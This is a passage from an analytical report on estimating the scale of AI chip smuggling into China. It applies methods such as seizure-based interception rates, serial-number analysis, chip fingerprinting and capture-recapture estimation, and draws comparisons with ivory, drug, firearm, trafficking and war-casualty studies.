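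Illegal transactions across all countries roughly tripled between 1998 and 2011, but the model can't estimate how many there were. If half of a country's seizures are reported, 20 reported seizures fit 100 transactions with a 40% seizure rate and 1,000 transactions with a 4% seizure rate equally well. The stand-ins for these rates can show that one country's rate is twice another's, but not whether the rates are 40% and 20% or 4% and 2%. Dividing one year's estimate by another's cancels the unknown scale, so the model can still estimate the trend.

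Underwood and colleagues therefore published an index with 1998 set to 100. Even with a true total, they could not have worked out how many elephants poachers killed each year, because nobody knew how much ivory came from stockpiles or how long a large shipment took to assemble. DNA from matched tusks can help answer such questions, but their model uses only counts and weights.

They suggested that the method could work for other contraband, such as drugs, where there are enough seizures, but there are far too few for chips. The ivory analysis left out any country with fewer than 30 seizures over the sixteen years, unless its seizures weighed at least 300 kg in total. Malaysian customs has linked at least five chip cases to one syndicate, and there is no international database of chip seizures to show what other countries have found.

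### Malaysia and Taiwan

Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to export or transship powerful US-origin AI chips. Its two best-documented seizures both took place in 2026 in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where goods can change planes without formally entering the country.

The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* that on 5 June officers found 72 servers declared as "computer components". The reported value was 16.7 million Singapore dollars, or about 13 million US dollars, including duties and taxes (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). On 15 October officers found 30 more servers, worth about $12.2 million. Customs officials said that both shipments were bound for another Asian country, which they did not name.

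The June servers come to about $180,000 each and the October ones to about $407,000, which suggests quite different machines. Eight H100s alone would cost about $240,000, so the June servers probably held fewer or cheaper chips, unless the shipper or customs undervalued them. The reports do not name a chip model, so any conversion into H100e is a guess.

With the 10% rule, the flow through Malaysia would be:

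$25 million ÷ 0.10 = $250 million

Two seizures are too few to support even that figure. If consignments are of similar size and each has exactly a 10% chance of being stopped, two seizures could plausibly result from anywhere between 3 and 70 consignments, worth about $40 million to $880 million in total. Uncertainty about the 10% would widen the range further.

The customs gap between Malaysia and China points to a much larger flow. It came to about $3.0 billion over 2024 and 2025, or $1.5 billion a year. If all of that was smuggled servers, and the same amount moved in 2026, the interception rate would be:

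25 ÷ (1,500 + 25) = 1.6%

However, the gap ends in December 2025, while the seizures come from June and October 2026. For all of 2024 and part of 2025, Malaysian officers had no permit rule to enforce. Once the rule existed, smugglers may have sent less through Malaysia or more through other countries. Customs may also have made further seizures without announcing their value. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that the syndicate's five or more cases involved a total of over 100 million ringgit of chips. The June and October seizures alone add up to about 102 million ringgit, so the other cases were either small or missing from the rounded total.

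Even so, the comparison limits which assumptions can be true together. If officers stop 10% of the flow, then either the flow has dropped to about a sixth of its earlier level or most of the customs gap was never smuggling. If the gap was smuggling and the flow has held up, officers stop less than 2%. The 40% rate for cocaine would imply a flow of about $63 million, which would fit only if the trade through Malaysia had almost disappeared.

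Taiwan has also begun to seize servers. Wondrasek writes that prosecutors in the port city of Keelung raided nine sites in mid-2026, including the offices of Supermicro's Taiwan branch, and seized about fifty servers before they left the island. In May the same prosecutors had detained three people over false export papers for Supermicro servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Taiwan had no law specifically against smuggling AI chips, so prosecutors relied on laws against forgery and false customs declarations.

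The Malaysian and Taiwanese seizures total about 152 servers, or roughly 1,200 chips at eight per server. Even if each chip were equivalent to 2.5 H100e, that would be 3,000 H100e, about 0.6% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 H100e smuggled into China in 2025. The seizures and the estimate also cover different years, but the seizures would have to be sixteen times larger to reach 10% of the estimate.

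### How well the method fits chips

Interception rates from the drug trade don't carry over to chips, because officers look for the two in different ways. Drug police have searched ships, planes and lorries for decades, and they have dogs and chemical tests. A restricted server looks much like a legal one, so an officer has to open the case or check a model number to tell them apart.

Chip seizures also depend heavily on where investigators already have suspicions. The Taiwanese seizures came out of a criminal investigation. Malaysian officers made theirs during inspections, but they had called in a Malaysian company for questioning after the June seizure, and they linked the October shipment to the same syndicate. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988) found that only 4% of the vessels that the Coast Guard boarded were carrying drugs, but about 12% were when officers had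 prior intelligence. An analyst who took the 12% as typical of all sea traffic would estimate far too large a flow. Dividing a few intelligence-led seizures by a rate meant for routine patrols can also make the estimate too low, because most of the traffic never came under suspicion.

Geography also distorts the count, because seizures cluster where a government has recently introduced controls or started to enforce old ones. A hub where no law forbids the re-export of chips will report no seizures, however many chips pass through. If Malaysian seizures doubled next year, the cause might be more smuggling, better-trained officers or a second syndicate that did not yet avoid the airport. With only a handful of cases, an analyst cannot tell which.

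Random inspections would make the method much stronger. Suppose 20,000 consignments of computer equipment pass through an airport's free trade zone in a year, and customs opens 1,000 chosen by lottery. If five contain restricted servers without permits, the best estimate is 100 such consignments in the whole year. If officers' ordinary work had stopped eight such consignments over the same year, the interception rate would be about 8%, which analysts could apply to later seizures at that airport. With only five finds, the true number of consignments could be anywhere from about 30 to 230, but the estimate would no longer depend on an interception rate for cocaine.

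Seizure data would not help much against a government hiding its own chips from treaty inspectors. Its customs officers would have orders to let the shipments in, so any seizures would have to be made by countries the chips passed through on the way.

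## Using serial numbers and matched pieces

Unlike a seized kilogram of cocaine, a seized server has a serial number that can link it to a production run and a sale. Analysts can use these numbers to estimate how many machines a maker produced or to trace a machine to its buyer. Wildlife investigators similarly use the DNA in tusks to trace ivory.

### The German tank problem

Suppose a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an outsider sees k of them at random. If the largest number seen is m, the factory has made at least m products. It has probably made somewhat more, because a small sample is unlikely to include the very last one. The usual estimate of the total, N, adds the average gap between the numbers seen:

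N = m + m/k − 1

Statisticians call this the German tank problem, because Allied analysts used serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War.

For example, suppose an investigator photographs five servers of one model, numbered 212, 430, 655, 901 and 1,150. The average gap is 1,150 ÷ 5 − 1 = 229, and adding it to the largest number gives an estimate of 1,379 servers. With five sightings, the investigator can be 95% confident only that the total is below about 2,100. With twenty sightings and the same largest number, the estimate would be about 1,200 and the 95% limit about 1,340.

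A single batch rarely starts at 1. If the first number is unknown, the analyst works from the spread between the smallest number seen, s, and the largest:

N = (m − s) × (k + 1) ÷ (k − 1) − 1

For the same five servers, this gives 938 × 6 ÷ 4 − 1 = 1,406. The statistician Leo Goodman covered both cases and tried his methods on 31 serial numbers from desks and bookshelves in his department at the University of Chicago, according to *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, a web article about his work.

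### The wartime estimates

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to analyse markings on captured German equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the division's estimates with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry. For monthly tank production, the figures were:

| Source of the figure | June 1940 | June 1941 | August 1942 |
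|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | 169 | 244 | 327 |
| Other Allied intelligence | 1,000 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| Speer's ministry | 122 | 271 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for June 1940 and within 10% for the other two months. The other intelligence estimates were four to eight times too high.

The analysts could not apply the formula directly to the chassis numbers, because the numbers had gaps. Each tank model started on a fresh block of 100 numbers, and factories often left the end of a block unused. For the Mark II tank, 42% of the numbers in the sample fell in the first quarter of a block and 10% in the last quarter. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how full the blocks were. Gearbox numbers were easier to use, because they ran in one or two unbroken series.

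Shortly before D-Day, the Allies needed to know how many Panther tanks Germany was making, but they had only two to examine. Their tyres were marked with the numbers of the moulds that made them. Among about 20 tyres from one maker, the highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77 ÷ 20 − 1, or about 80 moulds, which was also the division's estimate. The analysts asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, allowed for replacements and estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month. German records showed 276 for February 1944.

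Ruggles and Brodie also reported some large errors. The division underestimated the output of assault guns in 1942 by 71%, because field teams had neglected to record their markings. It estimated that Germany had made at least 670 V-2 rockets by mid-September 1944, but the true number was 1,900. The estimate was low because the early test rockets had a separate series of numbers. By counting parts, the division estimated that Germany made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably kept the true figure to 6,000 or fewer. An estimate of Huawei's output based only on logic dies could also be too high if another part is scarce.

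### Output is not diversion

The formula would help most with Huawei's production, since published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. If the chips had consecutive serial numbers, 30 random sightings would give the total with a typical error of about 3%. But Huawei could defeat the method by drawing serial numbers at random from a range much larger than its output. From 1940, German manufacturers replaced their names on tanks with codes but kept the serial numbers in order.

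Sightings of smuggled servers are also far from random, because the ones reporters hear about may all come from one or two orders. Five servers numbered 1,001 to 1,005 would give an estimate of 1,205 for total production, even if the maker had produced 50,000.

Even with perfect data, the formula estimates how many machines a company made, wherever they went. A total estimated from serial numbers seen in Shanghai would include servers used legally in Texas. To estimate the diverted share, an analyst has to find out where the other machines in the batch ended up.

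### Two tusks from one elephant

Samuel Wasser, a biologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues developed a way to link separate seizures of smuggled ivory, which has no serial numbers. They sorted the tusks in each large seizure by diameter, colour and gum line to find pairs from the same elephant, then tested only one tusk from each pair. Many tusks had no partner in the shipment. The group compared DNA from 38 large shipments that officials confiscated between 2011 and 2014, and found 26 pairs of tusks split among 11 shipments (University of Washington, 2018). On average, they had tested only about a third of the tusks in each seizure.

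If two tusks from one elephant leave Africa in different containers, the same exporter probably shipped both. Wasser, Torkelson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Combating Transnational Organized Crime by Linking Multiple Large Ivory Seizures* that poachers sell to middlemen, who sell to a few exporters, who fill containers with tonnes of tusks at a time. A middleman could have sold one tusk to each of two exporters, but this is less likely because the matched shipments left from the same port, nearly always within ten months of each other, and their tusks came from overlapping areas. The group identified what appeared to be the three largest smuggling cartels, based in Mombasa, Entebbe and Lomé.

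Exact matches are rare. If officers seize 10% of smuggled ivory and a laboratory tests a third of what they seize, a given tusk's missing partner has only about a 3% chance of being in the sample. Wasser's group therefore also began looking for tusks from parents, offspring and siblings. They tested 4,320 tusks from 49 seizures made between 2002 and 2019, totalling 111 tonnes, and linked most of the shipments (University of Washington, 2022). A family match is weaker evidence of a link than a pair of tusks from one elephant, since two rival gangs could hunt the same herd. The group also used phone records and shipping manifests, according to National Geographic.

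Ivory is sometimes labeled too. In Uganda in January 2019, officials seized 3.3 tons of ivory, much of which bore inventory marks from a stockpile that Burundi's government had sealed in 1989. *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles* supports this origin with radiocarbon tests showing that nine of eleven samples came from elephants that had died more than 30 years before the seizure. If a treaty inspectorate recorded the serial numbers of chips in a sealed store, it could identify chips taken from it in the same way.

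Wasser's matches show that a few networks handle much of the trade, but they do not give its size. A similar comparison for chips could give an interception rate. Suppose a front company smuggles all 1,000 servers from one order in many small consignments, and officers seize a consignment of 50. The maker's records list the other 950. If 95 of them turn up in other seizures, officers have seized about 10% of the rest. The rate for all smuggling would probably be lower, because the first seizure would lead officers to watch that company and route. Counting the serial numbers that appear on two independent lists can also give an estimate of the total.

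### Tracing guns and servers to a sale

Police have long traced guns this way. When American officers recover one, they can send its details to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which contacts the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the shop, to identify the first retail buyer. If the gun turned up at a crime scene soon after the sale, the buyer may have been supplying criminals. In war zones, the British organisation Conflict Armament Research records the markings on captured weapons and asks manufacturers and governments who bought them. One anti-tank missile it traced went from a factory in the European Union, through a sale to the United States, to Islamic State fighters in Iraq within two months.

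Trace results are a poor guide to the whole trade, because officers choose which guns to submit. In 2009 US government auditors reported that about 87% of the guns Mexico seized and ATF traced over five years came from the United States. But in 2008 Mexican authorities submitted only about 7,200 of the roughly 30,000 guns they seized. If they mainly sent guns with American markings, the American share of all seized guns was lower than 87%.

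The Gigabyte case is the closest equivalent for chips. TechSpot reports that Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese documents for a system with 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte matched them to a system it had sold in late 2025 to a Malaysian customer, which had promised in writing not to divert the servers. Gigabyte believed it had made smaller shipments to the same customer afterwards. Like a gun trace, this one stopped at the last recorded sale, and Gigabyte said it did not know how the machine had reached China.

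Reuters had separately reported that Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies had used to secure loans, much of it registered at the same data centre. If all of it were Nvidia servers with eight Blackwells each, at $500,000 per server, that would be up to 540 servers, or 4,320 chips. If the records also contain serial numbers, manufacturers could trace every machine on the list, and investigators would learn much more than they can from a single server.

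A seized server can tell investigators more than seized drugs can, because all the chips in a server or rack leave the factory together and appear in the maker's records as part of one order. One seized machine can therefore lead investigators to hundreds of others. Suppose eight seized servers all come from an order of 600. At most 600 servers from that order were diverted, but the lawful buyer may still have some of them. Inspectors could pick 60 serial numbers from the order at random and ask the buyer to produce those machines. If 15 were missing, the best estimate would be 150 diverted servers, with a 95% range of roughly 100 to 220.

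Tracing chips this way requires customs officers, journalists and researchers to record serial numbers, but the published accounts of Malaysia's seizures do not include any. It also requires cooperation from every company in the supply chain, because Nvidia may know which assembler bought a chip but not which reseller bought the finished server. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Incomplete records, like Nvidia's undercount of Megaspeed's purchases, would also defeat a trace, because a serial number missing from them could not be matched to a buyer.

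### Swapped labels and chip fingerprints

An auditor who checks only serial-number labels can miss diverted servers, because someone can move the labels to other machines. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that cameras filmed a defendant and another person removing labels with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. The defendants allegedly used the dummies again to deceive auditors from the US Commerce Department.

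Repairs can make serial numbers unreliable even without fraud. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. If a shop moves a working processor to another board, the board's serial number no longer identifies the processor.

An inspector can instead check a chip's identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. But someone with laboratory equipment and physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key and use it elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) therefore tried to identify chips by tiny differences from manufacturing. Their program makes many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it as a fingerprint. This order varies slightly from chip to chip.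 A starting number, or seed, changes the race each time, so a cheat cannot simply replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about three seconds. They used eight runs per chip and seed as a register and matched each remaining run to the closest one in it. The match identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Fingerprints from the same chip were usually similar, but an occasional run differed widely. Taking the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

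Distinguishing 24 chips is much easier than distinguishing a million. If one in every 10,000 pairs of chips had indistinguishable fingerprints, a test of 24 chips would probably include no such pair, but in a register of a million, each chip would have about 100 lookalikes. These would matter less to an inspector who only wanted to confirm that a chip matched its label, since a smuggler would have to find a lookalike to replace that particular chip. Tee and Happel say that researchers still have to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether an attacker could imitate a chip quickly enough to pass.

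The plan also depends on recording each chip's fingerprints before it is sold. If a chip is already in use, an inspector could fingerprint it during an audit to detect later swaps, but could not use that fingerprint to trace the chip to its original buyer. The program has to run on the chip itself, so investigators could test a server they had seized but not one in a data centre whose owner refused them access.

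## Estimating from the overlap between lists

Two investigators who separately record the serial numbers of smuggled servers can estimate the total number of servers from the overlap between their lists. If most of one list also appears on the other, they have probably found most of the servers, while a small overlap suggests that many are still hidden. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish, and researchers have since used it to estimate the numbers of drug users, trafficking victims and war dead. Analysts of chip smuggling could use it to estimate the detection rate from the overlap instead of guessing it.

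### Fish in a pond

Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, a report for the British Home Office, explains the idea with a pond. A biologist catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches another 100 and finds marks on 20 of them. Since the marked fish make up 20% of the second catch, they probably make up about 20% of the pond, which therefore holds about 500 fish. In general:

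N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is the total, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, and m is the number of members on both. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, after two biologists who used it.

The formula has no answer when the lists share nobody, and it tends to run high when they share only a few. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

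It gives 485 fish for the pond, with a 95% range of about 325 to 645. If the second catch had contained only four marked fish, the estimate would have been 2,039, and with three it would have been 2,549, so a single fish would have changed the estimate by a quarter. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* reports this difficulty with three sources of patient data, whose small overlap left a wide range of possible totals.

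### How the assumptions fail

A French hospital study, *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, applied Chapman's formula to two medical databases after checking a list of conditions. Apart from the requirement that every case is real, they come down to four:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on a two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The population is closed | Members leave and newcomers replace them between the lists | Too high |
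| The matching is perfect | One member appears under two names | Too high |
| | Two members look like one | Too low |
| Every member has the same chance of being listed | Some members are easier to find for both list-makers | Too low |
| | Members who are easy for one list-maker to find are hard for the other | Too high |
| The lists are independent | One list-maker passes names to the other | Too low |
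| | Being on one list keeps members off the other | Too high |

The pond example shows how large these errors can be. If half of the fish swim away between the catches and unmarked fish replace them, the second catch will contain about ten marked fish and the estimate will double to 1,000. The same thing happens if half of the marks fall off. If the biologist's assistant adds 20 more marked fish to the second catch, it will hold 120 fish, 40 of them marked, and the estimate will fall to 300.

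Unequal chances of being caught are a bigger problem because they are so common. Suppose that 200 of the 500 fish are bold and have a 40% chance of entering each net, while the other 300 are shy and have a 10% chance. Each catch will contain about 110 fish, and about 35 fish, nearly all of them bold, will be in both. The estimate is then 346 instead of 500. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, worked out how large this error can be. In one of their examples, two lists together covered a fifth of the population, and the estimate was only five-ninths of the true total.

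The statistician Anne Chao dealt with unequal chances by estimating a minimum instead of a total. If f₁ members appear on exactly one list and f₂ on exactly two, then:

N ≥ D + (t − 1) ÷ t × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

D is the number of different members seen and t is the number of lists. In the pond with bold and shy fish, the biologist sees 185 different fish, 150 of them once and 35 twice, which gives a minimum of 346, below the true number of 500. The bound assumes that the lists have similar reach and that being on one list does not make a member less likely to be on another. If it does, the bound can come out too high.

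### Three or more lists

With a third list, an analyst can measure some of the links between lists instead of assuming there are none. Three lists sort people into eight groups by which lists they are on. The analyst can count seven groups but has to estimate the eighth, the people on no list.

The usual tool is a log-linear model. For three lists A, B and C, it sets the logarithm of the number of people in each group equal to:

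c + a + b + d + (AB) + (AC) + (BC) + (ABC)

The terms a, b and d apply only to people on lists A, B and C respectively. The term AB applies only to people on both A and B, and measures how much more or less common this overlap is than chance would produce. None of these terms applies to people on no list, so the number of hidden people is e raised to the power c.

The full model has eight terms, but the analyst has only seven counts, so one term has to go. Analysts nearly always drop the last one, ABC. This amounts to assuming that the link between any two lists is equally strong among people on the third list and people off it. The hidden number is then:

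(on all three) × (on A only) × (on B only) × (on C only) ÷ [(on A and B only) × (on A and C only) × (on B and C only)]

With five lists there are 31 counts and many more possible terms, so the analyst also has to choose which of them to include.

### Different totals from the same data

In 2003 the statistician William Link proved that very different hidden totals can fit the same capture-recapture data when some members are harder to find than others. Three imaginary ponds illustrate the problem:

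| Fish in the pond | Chance of entering each net | First catch | Second catch | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% for all | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 800 | 50% for 50 fish, 10% for 750 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1,625 | 80% for 25 fish, 5% for 1,600 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

A biologist who counted 100, 100 and 20 fish could not tell which pond she was fishing. More data of the same kind would not help, because larger ponds with the same mix of fish would produce the same proportions. Link's result also covers studies with more than two catches.

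Binette and Steorts make the more general point that any method giving the right total in large samples has to assume some fixed relation between the people on no list and the people on at least one. The data contain no information about that relation. A log-linear model can fit all 31 observed counts perfectly and still be badly wrong about the thirty-second, the number of people on no list, so a good fit is not evidence that the estimated total is right.

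### Drug users and cannabis growers

*Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* notes that surveys seriously undercount people who use heroin or crack cocaine. European health agencies have therefore relied on overlapping official records. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examined the English data for 2009–10 in *Recapture or Precapture?*. Treatment services, arrest records and probation records together listed 192,551 users. Of these, 147,049 appeared only in treatment records, 4,491 only in arrest records and 14,038 only in probation records, while 1,868 appeared in all three.

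Jones and colleagues compared four models, each of which fits the seven counts perfectly:

| Assumption | Hidden users | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 147,049 × 14,038 ÷ 21,633 = 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 4,491 × 14,038 ÷ 349 = 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 147,049 × 4,491 ÷ 3,123 = 211,500 | 404,000 |
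| Any two lists are linked equally strongly on and off the third | 734,500 | 927,000 |

The last row is the standard choice, but experts considered its total impossible. It would mean that 2.7% of English adults under 65 used heroin or crack, more than three times the published estimate. When Jones and colleagues added prison records as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave 1.6 million.

The researchers blame referrals. Police send some arrested users to treatment, and courts put some on probation, so a person can appear on a second list only because they were on the first. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured". To test the effect, they simulated two populations of 200,000 users with known referrals between services. The standard model gave estimates of 173,800 for one and 306,500 for the other, so referrals can push a three-list estimate in either direction. For the second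 population, a model that included the actual pattern of referrals gave 199,800. Other models fitted the data just as well, so the analyst had to choose that one by knowing how the services worked, not by a statistical test.

They advise choosing lists that do not draw on one another. When that is not possible, analysts should record who referred each person and when, so that they can remove the precaptures before calculating.

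The Canadian criminologist Martin Bouchard applied the same logic to offenders in a 2007 study of cannabis growers in Quebec. He had only one list, police arrest records, but a grower can appear on it more than once. He used a formula by the statistician Daniel Zelterman, which estimates the average number of arrests per grower from the people arrested once and twice:

λ = 2 × f₂ ÷ f₁ and N = D ÷ (1 − e^−λ)

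If police arrest 1,000 growers once and 20 twice, λ is 0.04, and the 1,020 known growers come from a population of about 26,000. The approach suits crimes for which the police hold the only good records. It also gives a detection rate, which here is the risk of arrest, about 4%. But it assumes that an arrest doesn't change a grower's later risk. Growers who go to prison or give up after an arrest are less likely to be arrested again, which makes the population estimate too high. Closer police attention after an arrest makes it too low. No independent count of Quebec's growers exists to show which effect is larger.

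### Modern slavery in Britain

The longest dispute over the method concerns an official figure. Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, started from 2,744 potential trafficking victims recorded in Britain in 2013. They came from five lists supplied by local authorities, charities, police forces, other government bodies and members of the public, and only 221 were on more than one list.

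Silverman's log-linear model had a constant of 9.056, which gives an estimate of e^9.056, or about 8,570, hidden victims. Including the known victims, the total was about 11,300, with a 95% interval of 10,000 to 13,000. In the model, being known to a local authority multiplied a victim's odds of being known to a charity by about 4.6, perhaps because local authorities refer victims. Cases reported by the public seldom matched those known to charities, perhaps because the reports lacked detail. Silverman called the conclusions tentative, but the figure became the central one in government strategy.

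Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, criticised the estimate on two grounds. (Multiple systems estimation is capture-recapture with several lists.) The first was how Silverman chose which links to include. He added them one at a time, kept those that passed a significance test, and then calculated the interval as if he had known the right model in advance. Whitehead and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets with 8,432 hidden victims and analysed each in the same way. The 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time.

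Their other objection was to leaving out links among three lists. They fitted several models to the same 2,744 cases:

| Model | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six links between pairs of lists, chosen step by step | 11,313 | 9,900–13,000 |
| All ten links between pairs | 11,233 | 6,200–20,800 |
| Links among pairs and threes, with the weakest removed | 5,552 | 4,400–7,500 |
| All links among pairs and threes | 3,392 | 2,750–64,400 |

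The intervals in the first and third rows do not overlap. For the last row, they had to replace some zero counts with 0.1, and its interval is too wide to be useful. They concluded that researchers should stop using the method for this purpose and instead track the number of known victims, allowing for changes in how hard the authorities looked for them.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to a reply by Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), *Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"*, Vincent's group argued that the method was widely accepted and that a fair simulation would have left out the four links that Silverman's tests had rejected. Whitehead and colleagues answered that a sound method should work whatever the truth is. They also pointed to a simulation by Silverman's side,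 in which uncorrected intervals contained the truth 61.4% of the time, compared with 90% for intervals corrected for the choice of model. The correction widens the British interval only modestly, to between 9,300 and 14,300.

The correction largely meets the first objection but does not address links among three lists. Silverman (2019) had already conceded part of the point in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, which found that a small share of the possible models give rather different answers for Britain, and that other ways of fitting may select one of them. One of the two standard scores for comparing models favours the model that gives 5,552, and the other favours Silverman's. Chao's formula does not settle the matter either. It gives a minimum of about 14,600, above Silverman's whole range, because the five lists differ greatly in size and people on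 some lists seem less likely to appear on certain others.

Binette and Steorts tested the method on cases where the answer is known. They treated one list as a complete population and used the other lists to estimate its size. One such population was the 94 people on the local authorities' list, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists. Across 11 tests on British, Dutch and Australian data, typical estimates were 16% to 40% too low, depending on the model, and the 95% intervals contained the true number in only 60% to 90% of tests. Binette and Steorts still called the results highly encouraging. The tests were also easier than the real task, since everyone in them was already known to some organisation.

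In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 method, citing changes in the data and problems with the model. However, the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, calls it the cheapest and least biased option for Britain. The Rights Lab is not neutral, because Silverman gave it as his affiliation in 2019. Nobody can currently repeat the estimate with the main official database, because the Home Office merges several referrals of one person into a single record, which erases the overlap.

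### The war dead of Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used the method in 2003 to estimate how many people had died in the conflict between the state and the Maoist guerrillas of the Shining Path from 1980 to 2000. Its analysts matched six lists, which contained 21,951 different victims, and estimated 69,280 deaths, with a range of about 61,000 to 77,600.

*Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) explains that people killed by the Shining Path were likely to be on the commission's own list and unlikely to be on anyone else's. Such unequal chances can push an estimate too high. The commission had listed 9,034 of these victims, the human rights group COMISEDH 78, and the state ombudsman 198. With so little overlap, the analysts could not estimate the Shining Path's killings directly, so they estimated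 the total killed by both sides and subtracted an estimate of those killed by the state. This gave 31,331 deaths for the Shining Path and 20,458 for the state. Any error in the total or the state's figure carried over into the Shining Path's, just as errors in the counts of chips made and chips located carry over into the difference between them.

The economist Silvio Rendon criticised the subtraction in 2019. He made a direct estimate for the nine regions, out of 59, that had enough data and extended it to the rest, which gave 18,341 killings by the Shining Path. Two of the original analysts, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied in *Research and Politics* on 22 March 2019, according to *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), a post by HRDAG, the human rights group where Ball works. *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* (Ball, 2019)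 sets out their argument that nine hand-picked regions could not represent the country, that Rendon's method did worse in statistical comparisons, and that his estimates fell below the number of killings that interviewers had since documented. They accepted that the 2003 work could be improved.

The new evidence came from a government survey that became available after 2003 and raised the documented killings by the Shining Path to 17,687. In a rejoinder, Rendon pointed out that this was much closer to his estimate of 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331, and that the commission's method sometimes predicted negative numbers of killings. But closeness to the documented count is a weak argument, since the true total should be well above that count. Rendon's estimate implies only 654 undocumented killings in twenty years of rural war. The combined records also include 3,216 deaths with no identified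 killer. If the Shining Path was responsible for just over a fifth of those, the known cases alone would exceed his estimate.

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues then re-estimated the total with seven lists and a newer model, which lets groups of victims differ in how likely each list was to include them. They obtained 58,234 deaths on cautious assumptions and 65,958 on looser ones. A back-of-envelope check points the same way. The government survey had 20,468 names and the six old lists had 21,951. Together they contain 34,962 different people, so about 7,460 must be on both. The two-list formula then gives:

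20,468 × 21,951 ÷ 7,460 = about 60,000

*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) estimated 69,970 by assuming that the commission's and the ombudsman's lists were independent once the model had accounted for other differences. These estimates share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The government survey is better evidence because it was a large new list, and it added 13,000 names to the old ones without coming near the 2003 total. The division of blame between the two sides is less certain, because the original lists barely overlapped for one of them.

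### Two tables of smugglers

For AI chips, the nearest thing to a pair of published lists is in Epoch AI's smuggling report. One table lists the 12 alleged cases of diversion, and the other names six operations that sold chips inside China. Five names are in both: brokers called William and Mike, Leslie Zhou, a Shenzhen merchant and a college student. The calculation is:

12 × 6 ÷ 5 = 14.4

Chapman's version also gives about 14, which cannot be right. The two tables together already contain 13 different operations, so only one would be missing from them. But the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, and a month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips.

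The estimate is too low because the same articles supplied both lists. When a reporter described how a broker obtained chips and how he sold them, Epoch AI entered the case in both tables. That does no harm in Epoch's two separate models, but in capture-recapture those five names are precaptures, like drug users whom the police pass to a clinic. An analyst who struck them from the diversion table would have seven cases on one list and six on the other, with none in common. The simple formula would then have no answer, and Chapman's would give:

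8 × 7 ÷ 1 − 1 = 55

The figure of 55 is no better, because two lists with no overlap are compatible with almost any large total. The correction would give 55 for any two lists of these sizes that don't overlap.

### Two newspapers' sellers

The newspapers' own lists of sellers would be more promising. Neither has published its full list, so the overlap is unknown. Taking the counts as 70 and 100, the estimate would be 7,000 divided by the number of sellers on both:

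| Sellers on both lists | Different sellers found | Estimated total | With Chapman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | 140 | 140 |
| 20 | 150 | 350 | 340 |
| 10 | 160 | 700 | 651 |

Reporters from the two newspapers could find the overlap in an afternoon by comparing their notes. This would help check the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates for 2024, which both assumed 38 to 150 sellers. For the total to be 150 or fewer, the newspapers would need to have at least 47 sellers in common, or about two-thirds of the *Journal*'s list. If they had only 20 in common, the total would be more than 300.

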